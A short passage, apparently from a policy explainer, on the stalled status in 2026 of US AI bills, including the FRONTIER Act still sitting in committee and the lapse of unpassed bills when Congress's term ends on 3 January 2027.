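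The 18 months have not begun either. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the original FRONTIER Act as still in committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.
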